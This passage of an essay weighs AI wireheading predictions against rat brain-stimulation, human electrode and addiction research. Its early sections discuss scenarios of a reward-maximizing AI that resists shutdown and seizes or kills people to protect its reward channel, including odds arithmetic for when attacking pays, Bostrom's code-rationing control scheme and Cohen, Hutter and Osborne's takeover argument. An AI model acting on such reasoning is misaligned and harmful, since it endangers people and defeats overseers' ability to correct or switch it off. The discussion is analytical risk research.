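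Designers could try to use an AI's impatience. In the next chapter of his book, Bostrom describes an AI that wants secret codes, which its operators hand out one at a time as long as it cooperates. The AI wants the codes themselves, so it gains nothing by deceiving itself that it has them. The first code gives it 99% of all the value it could get, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. The next code is therefore always worth 99 times as much as all later codes together. If rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next code and cooperating less than 1%, the AI will cooperate, because no long-term plan could make up for the extra risk.

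Bostrom has doubts about the scheme. The AI might not trust its operators to keep handing out the codes, since they could change their minds or become incapacitated. If it thought they were more likely to stop than a rebellion was to fail, it would try to seize the codes. The operators would also need to be able to tell whether the AI was really doing what they wanted.

### People as a threat to the reward

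Moynihan and Sandberg write in The Conversation that we might be in trouble if their "super-junkie" AI judged that there was "even a nonzero probability" that humans would be an obstacle to its next fix. A nonzero probability isn't quite enough reason to attack people, because doing so can be dangerous for the AI as well.

Suppose the patient AI could launch an attack that would either remove every threat forever or get it shut down immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a perfectly secure reward is worth 10,000. An AI that faces a 1% daily risk of shutdown can expect only 99 if it does nothing, so it would attack even with a 2% chance of winning. If it had reduced its daily risk to 0.01%, it would need a better than even chance. With a daily risk of one in ten million, it would need to be more than 99.9% sure of winning. The AI has the strongest reason to attack when it is patient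 and people are likely to switch it off.

Yampolskiy lists two scenarios in which a machine's pursuit of reward is catastrophic. In one, the machine tries to convert all the matter in the universe into computer memory so that it can store an ever larger number as its total reward. In the other, it subdues or kills everyone so that nobody can interfere with its reward channel. He attributes the second scenario to Yudkowsky and comments that such a machine would be doing exactly what it was programmed to do, which is to maximize expected reward.

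The scenario about memory assumes that the machine's reward has no upper limit. Each additional binary digit of memory doubles the largest number the machine can store, so a machine built to maximize that number could always increase it by adding memory. A machine whose reward could not exceed 1 would gain nothing from extra digits. The scenario about killing doesn't need this assumption, because people could interrupt a limited reward just as easily as an unlimited one.

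Yampolskiy opens both his paper and his 2015 book chapter, *Wireheading, Addiction, and Mental Illness in Machines*, with Olds and Milner's rats, but neither catastrophic scenario depends on them. He warns against equating a machine that presses its own reward button with a person who seeks pleasure, since nobody knows how to make a computer feel pleasure or pain. He does think that taking away points a machine has already collected might provoke a dangerous defensive reaction. Like the two scenarios, that reaction would follow from maximizing a score, whether or not the machine could feel pain.

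Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) set out the argument more formally in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They imagine a box with a screen that shows how good the state of the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can't tell from its experience so far whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If it receives a reward of 1, it has learned that it needs to control only what the camera sees.

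The rest of the argument is close to Bostrom's. People might take the paper away, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to make sure they can't. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a good way to keep long-term control of the reward is to eliminate potential threats and protect the equipment with all available energy, some of which people need to grow food.

They list six assumptions behind this and accept that almost all are open to dispute. The agent has to be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it has to understand when an experiment is worth doing. It must not have a strong built-in preference for the goal its designers intended. The experiment with the paper has to have little downside for the agent. The agent also needs enough ways of acting to make a takeover possible, and it has to be able to beat less capable opponents when winning is possible.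 None of the assumptions is about animals or addicts. One remedy they discuss is an agent that plans only a short way ahead, as one would expect from the table above.

Other books on AI risk use biology for different purposes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses self-stimulating animals to explain wireheading, then asks whether it could happen to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He argues separately that a machine would disable its own off switch, using the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training will similarly give AIs goals that nobody intended,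 and that a powerful AI would take resources to achieve them even if it didn't want reward.

### A dispute about what addicts are like

The two sides argue about the comparison with a drug addict in *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of Numenta, a company that develops AI modelled on the brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The first participant claims that an animal or AGI able to modify its own brain would get itself addicted to some easily obtained reward, and would then be "no more dangerous than an out-of-control drug addict".

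The same participant also says that addicts routinely do things they would once have considered unconscionable to get more drugs. Most addicts can do only limited damage because they have the abilities of one person, often in poor health. An AGI with an addict's priorities and far greater abilities could do much more damage.

Another participant suspects that the two sides are picturing different characters, and asks the others to imagine a man whose only goal is to understand the brain. One version is an obsessive who searches through neuroscience books without stopping to eat, drink or sleep, and dies after a couple of days. The other is "cold and calculating". He charms investors, recruits good staff, steals secrets from rival laboratories, and eats and sleeps well because he needs his health to succeed. He is kind to his employees only because he doesn't want them to leave.

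The obsessive resembles the rat of popular legend, which presses its lever until it dies. He also does badly by his own standard, since he learns very little about the brain in two days. An AI that is good at getting what it wants over a long period will behave more like the calculating man. The participant thinks an AGI could have either character, depending on how its designers build and train it.

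The participants also discuss whether very high reward would impair a machine's thinking. People can't think clearly during an intense high, perhaps because the brain's dopamine-based reward system also plays a part in ordinary thought. If an AGI had the same weakness, someone could simply turn it off. But the designers might, on purpose or by accident, build an AGI that thought normally at any level of reward. If it was the calculating kind, it would presumably be willing and able to take control of its off switch.

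For a reinforcement learning agent, a larger reward is only a larger number, which doesn't by itself interfere with the calculations that produce a plan. An AI that kept learning after fixing its reward at the maximum could still deteriorate, because every action would bring the same reward and training could no longer favour good plans over bad ones. But this might take a long time, and a capable AI could foresee it. If the AI knew that it would soon be unable to defend itself, it would have a reason to arrange its defences before tampering with its reward.

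A participant on the reassuring side then makes a better argument from the behaviour of addicts. Serious addicts often have friends and relatives who might intervene. They usually put just enough effort into hiding their habit to keep other people away, and they don't often imprison or kill their families. A calculating AGI would likewise choose a way to protect its off switch that took little effort, because killing everyone would use a lot of resources and be unnecessary.

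In the participant's own example of a method that needs few resources, however, the AGI kills the first person who tries to reach the switch and announces that it will kill anyone else who tries. After dozens or hundreds of deaths, people leave it alone. This is a limited form of the seizure prediction. The participant agrees that the AGI would use violence to protect its reward, and disagrees only about how far it would go.

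The participant who described the calculating man replies with a comparison to chess. Alice is almost certain to beat Bob, but she still takes his pawn because it is her turn and that is her best move, even though it raises her chance of winning only from 99.999% to 99.9991%. Similarly, an AGI that had dealt with everyone near its off switch would turn to the next danger, such as a widespread power cut, a nuclear war, or a clever person with a plan it hadn't thought of.

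This comparison leaves out the downsides of acting. Alice has to make some move, and she loses nothing by taking the pawn. An AGI can choose to do nothing, and a war against humanity would use up time and equipment and might go wrong. The other side also asks how any human could surprise an AGI so much more capable than people. If none could, eliminating people would add very little to its security. Alice's reasoning applies to an AGI that can expand safely using almost no resources, but one that would have to risk its reward to expand further might settle for hiding or deterrence.

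The addict who hides a habit also has reasons for restraint that an AI might lack. The participant who compared the AGI to Alice accepts the analogy with addicts, but points out that they still have the usual human motives as well as the wish for drugs, including a strong reluctance to kill their friends. An addict's family is safe partly because the addict loves them and partly because killing them would bring in the police. A reward maximizer has only the second kind of reason, which disappears once nobody can punish it. The participant hopes people will learn to build AGIs with an equally strong reluctance to kill, but is much less certain that they will, or that every programmer on Earth would follow the instructions.

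Another participant doubts that an intelligent machine would have such an unbounded desire. People who are cold don't jump into boiling water, and people who are hungry stop eating when they are full. People can also recognise addiction as damaging and take steps against it, so the participant expects something more intelligent than a person to notice this kind of insanity in itself. The reply in the forum is that nobody serious thinks the problem is unavoidable, and that an AGI which wanted things "but not too much" could be a step towards safety if someone could specify exactly what that meant. But noticing an obsession isn't enough to make an agent give it up. People judge an addiction to be damaging because it harms other things they care about, such as their health, work or families, and an AI that cared only about reward would have no such reason to stop.

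## What brain-stimulation experiments show about neglect of other needs

A reward maximizer is built to care only about reward, but a rat starts out with other interests, and writers on AI cite the rat experiments as proof that direct reward can drive out all of those interests. Yampolskiy writes that self-stimulation "completely displaced all interest in sex, sleep, food and water" and led to an early death. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) says that the rats got addicted to the button, "even forgetting to eat and sleep". Biology can support the idle prediction and the seizure prediction only if something like this is true, because a rat that still wanted food would be neither lost in bliss nor single-minded about its lever.

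Everitt and colleagues cite the 1954 paper for their claim. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also cites it, and describes the rats as stimulating themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards like food. But the 1954 box contained no food, so the experiment could not show that rats neglect it. Turchin and Denkenberger replace the electric current with cocaine in their account.

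*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the most dramatic version, in which mother rats abandon their pups and researchers have to disconnect some animals after 24 hours to keep them from starving. It attributes a rate of 7,000 presses an hour to the 1954 paper, but Olds reported that rate four years later, for a single region of the brain. It also claims that monkeys chose stimulation over survival, and concludes that this is a fundamental feature of reward systems across species.

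Its source for the monkeys is Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*. They put electrodes into eight squirrel monkeys and two rhesus monkeys, which sat in a chair and touched a brass bar to get 0.3 seconds of current. Some of the neurons that the rewarding current activated also responded when a hungry monkey got food. The monkeys stimulated themselves less once they had eaten their fill, which is close to the opposite of what a reward that overrides hunger would produce.

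Other writers are more careful. In The Conversation, Moynihan and Sandberg write that the early stories of rats pressing until they starved were a rumour, but that later experiments did seem to show self-starvation. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also credits later experiments with showing that rats preferred stimulation to food "to the point of starvation". Such experiments were done, and their results depended heavily on when the rats could eat.

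### Food and current in the same half-hour

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one short session a day in which they could eat or press a lever for brain stimulation. Some rats gave up their only meal of the day to press the lever. Spies, also in 1965, offered hungry rats a series of separate choices between food and stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in feeding, chose stimulation even after a long time without food. Rats with electrodes elsewhere did not show this preference.

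Psychologists used the term "self-starvation" when a hungry animal preferred electrical brain stimulation to food, so a rat could count as self-starving without dying.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, asked whether a rat that neglected food would also neglect water. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and kept the 16 that pressed readily for stimulation. Each rat went without water for 23½ hours a day, then had 30 minutes in a box with a lever that delivered a few drops of water. Once the rat was pressing steadily, they switched on a second lever on the opposite wall, which delivered 0.3 seconds of current per press. The rats had a choice between the two levers for four days. After two weeks of rest with plenty of food and water, they went through the same procedure with food pellets in place of water.

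Eight of the 16 rats almost completely neglected water, and the same eight neglected food. The other eight kept pressing for both at a steady rate. Seven of the neglectful rats had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the ventral tegmental area, where many of those fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The neglectful rats had also pressed faster for current before the competition began, so the strength of the reward may explain the difference, though Rossi and Stutz note that they could not separate its effect from that of electrode location.

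The experiment is good evidence that some rats will forgo food for stimulation. They grew hungrier and thinner over the four days and still didn't return to the food lever. But the current did not interfere with eating or drinking in half of the rats that would work for it, so neglecting food can't be a general effect of direct reward.

### Did the current remove hunger?

Current could stop a rat from eating in two ways. It might interfere with hunger, so that the rat no longer wanted food. Spies suggested something like this, and Routtenberg thought that changes in temperature, blood sugar and activity might also reduce food intake. Or the rat might still want food but want the next pulse more.

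To tell these apart, Rossi and Stutz recorded on tape exactly when each rat stimulated itself during the competition. They later disconnected the stimulation lever and played the tape back, so that the rat received the same pattern of current without having to do anything for it. If the current removed hunger or thirst, the rat should again have ignored the food or water lever. But free stimulation caused no significant drop in pressing for food or water, even in the eight rats that had neglected both when they had to work for the current.

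This result contradicts the claim that stimulation displaces all interest in food and water. The rats were still interested in food, and they ate as soon as they no longer had to attend to the current. The result also fits poorly with the idle prediction. An AI that has permanently set its reward to the maximum is more like the rat with the tape than the rat with the lever, because its reward arrives whatever it does, and the rat with the tape got up and ate. An AI with no goal except reward would have nothing else to pursue, but that follows from its having only one goal. The rat experiment doesn't show that reward would take away an AI's other goals.

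Other experiments show that the current often works together with the body's needs. Olds tested rats hungry one day and full the next. At one level of current, a rat pressed three times as often when hungry as when full. Stimulation at another site, in the forebrain, made a rat eat almost 50% more, and the rat pressed more than 1,000 times an hour to get that stimulation. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every animal that ate in response to hypothalamic stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate. Another of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the caudate nucleus, stopped pressing entirely when its testosterone fell after castration, and started again after injections.

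### Food at all hours

In the competition experiments, a rat that spent the session pressing the lever for brain stimulation missed its only chance to eat that day. When food is always available, a rat can press for hours, eat when its hunger outweighs its desire for more stimulation, and then resume pressing.

Valenstein and Beer gave one rat continuous access to stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day and 840,000 in all, and showed no sign of stopping before they ended the test. The rat must still have left the lever regularly, because it could not have lived for 20 days without water. If it pressed once or twice a second, as Olds's rats did once they got going, 42,000 presses would have taken between 6 and 12 hours, leaving at least half of each day for everything else. One rat is enough to show that unlimited access to a strong reward need not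 be fatal. Stimulation didn't eliminate sleep either, since the Olds rat that pressed for 26 hours slept afterward.

Shizgal notes in *On the neural computation of utility* that rats readily substitute brain stimulation for food and water in an open economy, where the experimenters also feed them at other times. They can do so because they will be fed whatever they do. In a closed economy, where rats have to earn all their food in the experiment, demand for food and demand for stimulation respond differently to the number of presses each reward requires. Steven Hursh and Benjamin Natelson found in 1981 that when both rewards required more presses, rats cut back on stimulation but kept up their food intake.

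Green and Rachlin, in *Economic Substitutability of Electrical Brain Stimulation, Food, and Water*, varied the relative amount of work that two levers required. Rats were quickest to switch to the lever requiring less work when both delivered brain stimulation, and slowest when one delivered food and the other water. In *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model*, five rats had to hold down a lever for a set total time to earn each burst of current. How hard they worked depended on both the strength of the current and the time required to earn it. So rats do weigh stimulation against the work and time it takes, but they seem to be bad at taking later harms into account.

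Rossi and Stutz's preferred explanation points the same way. They think that the rats simply preferred a reward that was very strong and came immediately. Suppose a rat that never eats survives for ten daily sessions, while one that spends a third of each session eating lives for another 600 days. The first rat gets ten full sessions of stimulation. The second gets the equivalent of 400. A rat that wanted as much stimulation as possible over its life would therefore eat. With a daily discount factor γ, starving brings the higher total only if

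1 − γ¹⁰ > ⅔

which requires γ to be below about 0.9. (The second rat's life is so long that its end makes no difference at these values.) The starving rat is thus a poor model of a patient reward maximizer, which would look after anything it needed to keep receiving reward. If an AI resembled the rat in this respect, it would belong with the impatient AIs that gain nothing from spending a month without reward to build defences.

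### When the current stops

The seizure prediction holds only if the agent will work to protect its supply, not merely to use it. Rats give up quickly when the supply fails. Shizgal describes a typical experiment in which a rat waits behind a barrier at one end of a six-foot alley, with a lever at the other end. When the experimenter gives the rat some free stimulation, it becomes alert, sniffs around, grabs the top of the barrier and hops as if trying to get over it. When the barrier opens, it sprints to the lever. But if the experimenter turns off the current at the lever, the rat adjusts within a few trials. It still gets the free stimulation at the start, but it stays where it is, then lies down and yawns.

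The free stimulation matters because it has a strong aftereffect. A rat that has just been stimulated runs faster for more, and experimenters often give an animal a free pulse to get it pressing again after a break. This may help explain why rats give up so quickly, since part of their drive comes from the last pulse and fades after it. An agent like that would want its reward least after someone had cut it off for a while, but the seizure prediction is that it would fight then.

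However, rats don't always need a first dose of stimulation before they will work for more. Those in Olds's maze improved from day to day even on the first run of the morning, when they had received no current since the day before, because they remembered where the reward was. Experimenters have also kept rats working on schedules about as demanding as those used with food by having them press one lever to bring out a second lever that delivers the current. Rats can therefore work for delayed stimulation if they have learned that the work leads to it.

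Shizgal also reports behaviour closer to defending the reward. At many sites the current has unpleasant side effects, but researchers can reduce these by choosing the site and settings carefully. A rat will then press a lever to start a long period of stimulation and ignore a second lever that would end it. If the experimenter interrupts the current, the rat immediately rushes back to the first lever and restarts it. Shizgal infers that a rat would try to prevent such interruptions if it could. This is a reasonable guess, but preventing an interruption is much harder than restarting the current, because the rat would have to learn what tends to cause interruptions rather than just repeat what worked a moment ago.

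Rats don't always push for the strongest reward they can get, although Yampolskiy writes that our appetite for pure pleasure "appears to be insatiable". *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, a graph on a university website, shows the current that two rats chose when they could control it. Every press on either lever delivered a burst of stimulation, but one lever also raised the current slightly and the other lowered it. By switching between the levers, both rats kept the current within a fairly narrow range in tests that lasted six hours for one rat and four for the other. Stronger current may have brought more of the side effects that Shizgal mentions, so the graph doesn't prove that the rats had as much reward as they wanted. It does show that an animal that controls the current may settle below the maximum, whereas a reward maximizer that could raise its own reward without any side effects would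 have no reason to stop there.

### Wanting and liking

The idle prediction usually assumes that the rat is enjoying itself. Newspapers announced the discovery of a "pleasure area" in 1954, and Olds used similar language soon afterwards. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that wanting (being driven to seek something) and liking (enjoying it) depend on partly separate brain systems. The two normally go together, because animals seek what they enjoy, but either can change without the other. Dopamine, a chemical messenger that many of the rewarding electrodes affect, seems to be much more involved in wanting than in liking.

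Researchers can judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein used these reactions to test whether electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which made rats eat, also made food more pleasant. If it did, the rats should have licked their lips more when given sugar solution with the current on. They did not, and some reacted as if the taste had become worse, so the current made them eat food that they apparently liked no better than before.

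Rewarding stimulation may still be pleasant. Berridge and Valenstein tested reactions to food, not to the current itself, and Shizgal accepts that the signal from an electrode can reach awareness as pleasure, but argues that it doesn't have to. In his account, the current imitates the signal the brain uses to rate how good something is, but carries no information about what the thing is, so the rat learns that the lever delivers something valuable but can't tell what.

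If the rat wants the current without much enjoying it, its constant pressing is not a sign of contentment, and the idea of a machine sinking into bliss loses its main biological basis. A craving rat seems to better support the prediction that such a machine would seize control. But Bostrom's AI acts on calculation rather than craving, and nobody has found that kind of calculation in self-stimulating rats.

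### People with electrodes

Humans can plan and know that somebody else controls the switch, so they should be a better test than rats. But there are very few human cases, and most involve seriously ill patients.

From the 1950s onwards Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in patients with conditions such as epilepsy and schizophrenia, and let some of them press buttons to stimulate themselves. According to Moynihan and Sandberg in The Conversation, patients B-10 and B-12 reported extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it, and one subject called the feeling "better than sex". In Heath's own account, however, the button B-10 pressed most often felt less good than another. It gave him the sense that he was about to recall a memory, which never quite came. He found this frustrating but kept pressing in the hope of recalling it, which looks a lot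 like wanting without liking.

Another patient, B-19, was a gay man whose sexual orientation Heath tried to change by pairing stimulation with heterosexual material. Heath believed he had succeeded, but Moynihan and Sandberg say there is no evidence of it. In one three-hour session B-19 pressed his button as many as 1,500 times. He objected when the staff disconnected him, but he did so by complaining to them, the people who controlled his supply. These were short laboratory sessions run by a researcher eager for dramatic results, so they can't show whether a person with permanent access would neglect everything else.

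The best evidence on that question is a single case that Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Turchin and Denkenberger quote it at length. The patient was a woman with severe chronic pain, although Everitt and colleagues cite her as an example of someone treated for mental illness. Doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and given her a dial to control it. The stimulation produced erotic sensations but never an orgasm. She could leave it on continuously at 75% of maximum strength, and she often added short bursts at full strength.

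At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over the last two years that Portenoy and colleagues describe, she had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, at times drank too much water, and became almost completely inactive.

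This electrode case comes closest to the idle prediction, but the woman was anxious, not content. Unlike the rats, she had a reward that stayed on without any pressing, yet it did not satisfy her. She did little for her family or household, but she frequently tampered with the device to get more current. Someone predicting an AI's behavior from her case would expect it to neglect its work and keep interfering with its own hardware.

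At times she also begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, which neither prediction allows for. A reward maximizer would never ask anyone to take its reward away. She would demand the stimulator back after a short while, but she had evidently kept other wishes that conflicted with the stimulation and were sometimes strong enough to outweigh it. So even this extreme case doesn't show direct reward driving out every other motive.

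### What is left of each prediction

The evidence supports the prediction that a wireheading AI would neglect other activities, but not that it would sit in a stupor. A strong reward that an agent has to keep working for can crowd out nearly everything else it could do, at least when both must fit into the same half-hour. The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode shows that this neglect can last for years. But most of the animals were extremely busy, and rats that received stimulation without having to work for it still ate their meals.

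The experiments support only part of the prediction that a wireheading AI would seize control of its reward supply, the part about effort. Rats cross painful grids, restart interrupted stimulation at once and remember overnight where to find more. The woman went further and tampered with the equipment. But all of this effort went into getting reward immediately or getting more of it. No rat in these experiments made its future supply safer, and the rats that starved were giving theirs up. The woman handed control of her supply to her family. An electrode provides a steady source of reward through a lever or dial, so its owner usually has little to plan for. People who depend on drugs, by contrast, have to find the next dose, pay for it and keep others from taking it.

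## What addiction research shows about stupor, craving and planning

A person addicted to heroin spends part of the day under the influence of the last dose and part of it getting the next. The idle prediction about a wireheaded AI is based on the first part of the day, and the seizure prediction is based on the second. Addiction researchers also distinguish drug taking, which the drug already in the body strongly affects, from drug seeking, which happens when the person or animal has none. A stupor is an effect of taking the drug, so we can't infer from it what an addict does after the drug wears off.

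### Heroin users in Baltimore

*The Day-to-Day Criminality of Heroin Addicts in Baltimore* (Ball, Shaffer and Nurco, 1983) has some of the most detailed figures on how addicts spend their days. It covers 354 men, randomly sampled from more than 7,500 opiate users whom the city's police had arrested or identified between 1952 and 1976. Interviewers who knew the local drug scene spent about three hours with each man, asking him to divide his life into periods on and off opiates and to say how often he had committed each type of offence in each period. Ball and colleagues counted crime-days, which are 24-hour periods in which a man committed at least one offence of a given type, excluding drug use and possession.

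Over about nine years at liberty after they first became addicted, the men had 774,777 crime-days, or almost 2,200 each. Theft made up 38% of the total, drug dealing 27%, confidence tricks and forged cheques 8%, and violence 2%. The remaining quarter included gambling, pimping and handling stolen goods. This total counts a day twice if a man both stole and sold drugs on it. In an earlier analysis of 243 of the men, which counted each day only once, they committed crimes on 248 days a year while addicted and 41 while not. According to an abstract of the 1983 study, *Day-to-Day Criminality of Heroin Addicts in Baltimore*, 88% of the crimes occurred during periods of addiction. That share also depends on how much of the nine years the men spent addicted, so the yearly rates are a better comparison.

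These men can't have spent most of their time in a stupor. The police already knew about all of them, so they were not typical of everyone who uses heroin, and the figures come from their own accounts. A separate check against official records found no sign that they hid or exaggerated their crimes, though they often got dates wrong by a year. The study shows that people addicted to heroin can be active almost every day for years, with much of that activity aimed at getting money or drugs.

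The study gives less support to the idea that addicts remove threats to their supply, because violence, the closest type of offence, was the rarest. Most of the crimes got the men something they could soon spend, sell or use.

Addicts also have to work harder when their drug costs more. Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, report that American soldiers in Vietnam could buy almost pure heroin for about $6 a day, while a street bag in the United States cost $20 and was only about 10% pure. Most of the soldiers who used heroin smoked it, usually less than once a day and generally when they were behind the lines or on leave. They didn't need to steal all day to pay for it. High prices therefore partly explain why addicts hustle constantly, much as the equipment partly explains why the rats pressed so many times. An AI that has set its own reward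 to the maximum doesn't have to work for each further unit, so it resembles the soldier with cheap heroin more than the thief in Baltimore, unless somebody threatens to cut off its reward.

### Rats with unlimited drugs

The story of the rat that presses its lever until it dies fits one drug experiment much better than the 1954 experiment. In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise of Concordia University in Montreal published a study in which rats could inject themselves with either cocaine or heroin for a month, through a tube in the jugular vein. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a news report from that July, the 23 rats were in two groups, and 90% of the cocaine group died, compared with 36% of the heroin group. The rats on cocaine tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight.

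Cocaine is toxic, so poisoning as well as neglect may have caused these deaths. Bozarth and Wise thought the purity of their supply might explain some of them. An AI does not poison itself by changing a number in its memory.

The heroin group is a better test of the prediction of idleness, because people associate heroin with lying in a stupor. These rats had free access to the drug, and they generally kept grooming, held their weight and stayed in good health, though about four of them died.

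### A choice between a drug and something else

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues tested whether rats would give up a drug for another reward, which Bozarth and Wise had not done. Every day each rat sampled two levers, then made eight choices between them, ten minutes apart. One lever delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no calories. The rats had food and water in their home cages, so hunger and thirst did not force the choice.

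Ninety-four percent of the rats offered a choice between cocaine and saccharin preferred the saccharin. A group of 43 rats that had never had either reward clearly preferred saccharin by the second day, and chose cocaine only about 16% of the time. The cocaine did affect the rats. It made them run around their cages, more so after repeated doses, and rats whose other lever delivered nothing learned to prefer the cocaine lever.

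Lenoir and colleagues then tried to get the rats to prefer cocaine. They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, but the rats still preferred saccharin. The saccharin water arrived within two seconds while cocaine took about six to act, so they delayed the water by up to 18 seconds. This weakened the preference slightly but did not reverse it. The preference grew stronger when they required eight lever presses for either reward instead of two.

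The result also held for rats with a heavy cocaine habit. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 milligrams. Researchers treat such escalation as one sign of addiction in animals. When these rats could choose, they quickly came to prefer saccharin too. So did rats that had spent the previous hour injecting themselves with cocaine. A follow-up, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strong the preference was by requiring more lever presses for sweet water, up to 16 times as many as for cocaine, until the rats switched.

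Lenoir and colleagues pooled 18 earlier papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward, far more than sweet water does. Yet most of their own rats chose water sweetened with saccharin over cocaine. This challenges the idea that a reward delivered straight to the brain must beat anything the world can offer. One possible reason for the rats' choice is that cocaine also activates the brain's stress systems. However, rats with a heavy cocaine habit still preferred saccharin even though they no longer hesitated before taking the drug.

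Monkeys have behaved differently. In earlier experiments, most of them preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even after severe weight loss, and in one study all of them preferred the highest dose to a sugar pellet. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that the food in most of these studies was not sweet enough to compete, but they accept that primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats. The rats' choices are therefore not a safe guide to what people would choose.

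Rats can also prefer company to drugs. Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) gave rats two levers, one that infused a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The published paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), reports the same preference regardless of the drug, the dose or the rat's score on an addiction scale based on a psychiatric manual. The preference weakened when rats had to wait for the other rat or were punished for choosing it.

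Venniro's team also measured craving, by counting how often a rat pressed for methamphetamine in a 30-minute test during abstinence. Among rats that had stopped because the experimenters withheld the drug, males pressed about 15 times on the first day and 35 on the fifteenth, and females about 25 and 38. Among rats that had given up the drug for company, both sexes pressed about 20 times on both days. So the growth of craving depended on how the rats had stopped as well as on the drug's effects.

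*Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, a newer study, suggests why company can compete with drugs. Rats learned to work for contact with young rats. They also worked to have researchers artificially activate the neurons that this contact had activated. Company and drugs therefore seem to act on the same reward system.

The experiments undermine the claim that addiction eliminates an animal's other interests. But a reward maximizer has no other interests, so the experiments give no reason to expect it to be as easily distracted as the animals were.

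### Mice that accept electric shocks

Researchers can also test how strongly an animal wants a reward by attaching a punishment to it. Pascoli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, did this without any drug. They used optogenetics, letting mice press a lever to shine a laser on their own dopamine neurons, which were genetically modified to respond to light. This resembles the old electrode experiments but is more selective, because the light activates only the modified cells.

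Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) reports that the mice pressed avidly to stimulate themselves for 40 minutes a day over almost two weeks. Then a random third of presses also gave them a brief foot shock. About 60% of the mice kept pressing, while the other 40% pressed much less. The two groups had stimulated themselves about equally before the shocks began, so the amount of earlier reward can't explain the difference.

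Pascoli and colleagues found that the mice that persevered had stronger connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in decisions, to the dorsal striatum, which is active in voluntary movement. When the researchers weakened these connections, those mice became less willing to risk a shock. When they strengthened the connections in the other mice, those mice began to press despite the shocks. The change lasted six days.

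Other experiments have found the same split. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, used cocaine instead of the laser, and only a fraction of the mice continued when they risked a shock. In a newer study, *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, mice poked their noses into a hole to switch on the laser, and every third stimulation came with a shock. The mice that persevered and the mice that gave up had worked about equally hard in a test where each reward took more effort than the last. Persevering despite the shocks therefore seems to reflect something other than a stronger appetite for the reward.

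Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, also report that mice kept pressing for direct stimulation of their dopamine neurons without slowing down, whereas mice working for food slow down once they are full. But when the number of presses required per stimulation changed, the mice adjusted their pressing in a way that suggested they were aiming for a particular rate of stimulation, not an ever-increasing one.

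All of this is better evidence that animals will persist in seeking a reward than that they will defend their supply of it. The mice that persevered accepted shocks to get the next burst of light. They had no way to disconnect the shocks or to stop the experimenter from ending the session, so the experiments can't show whether a mouse would try.

### Tolerance, withdrawal and craving

Tolerance means that the same dose of an addictive drug has less effect after repeated use. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* describes an experiment that used electrodes to measure a related change in the reward system. Some rats had access to cocaine for one hour a day and others for six. The researchers regularly measured each rat's reward threshold, the weakest brain stimulation that it would still work for. In the six-hour rats, the threshold rose from session to session and did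 not return to its starting level in between. It began to rise before their cocaine intake did, and the two increases were closely related. Neither the threshold nor cocaine intake rose in the one-hour rats.

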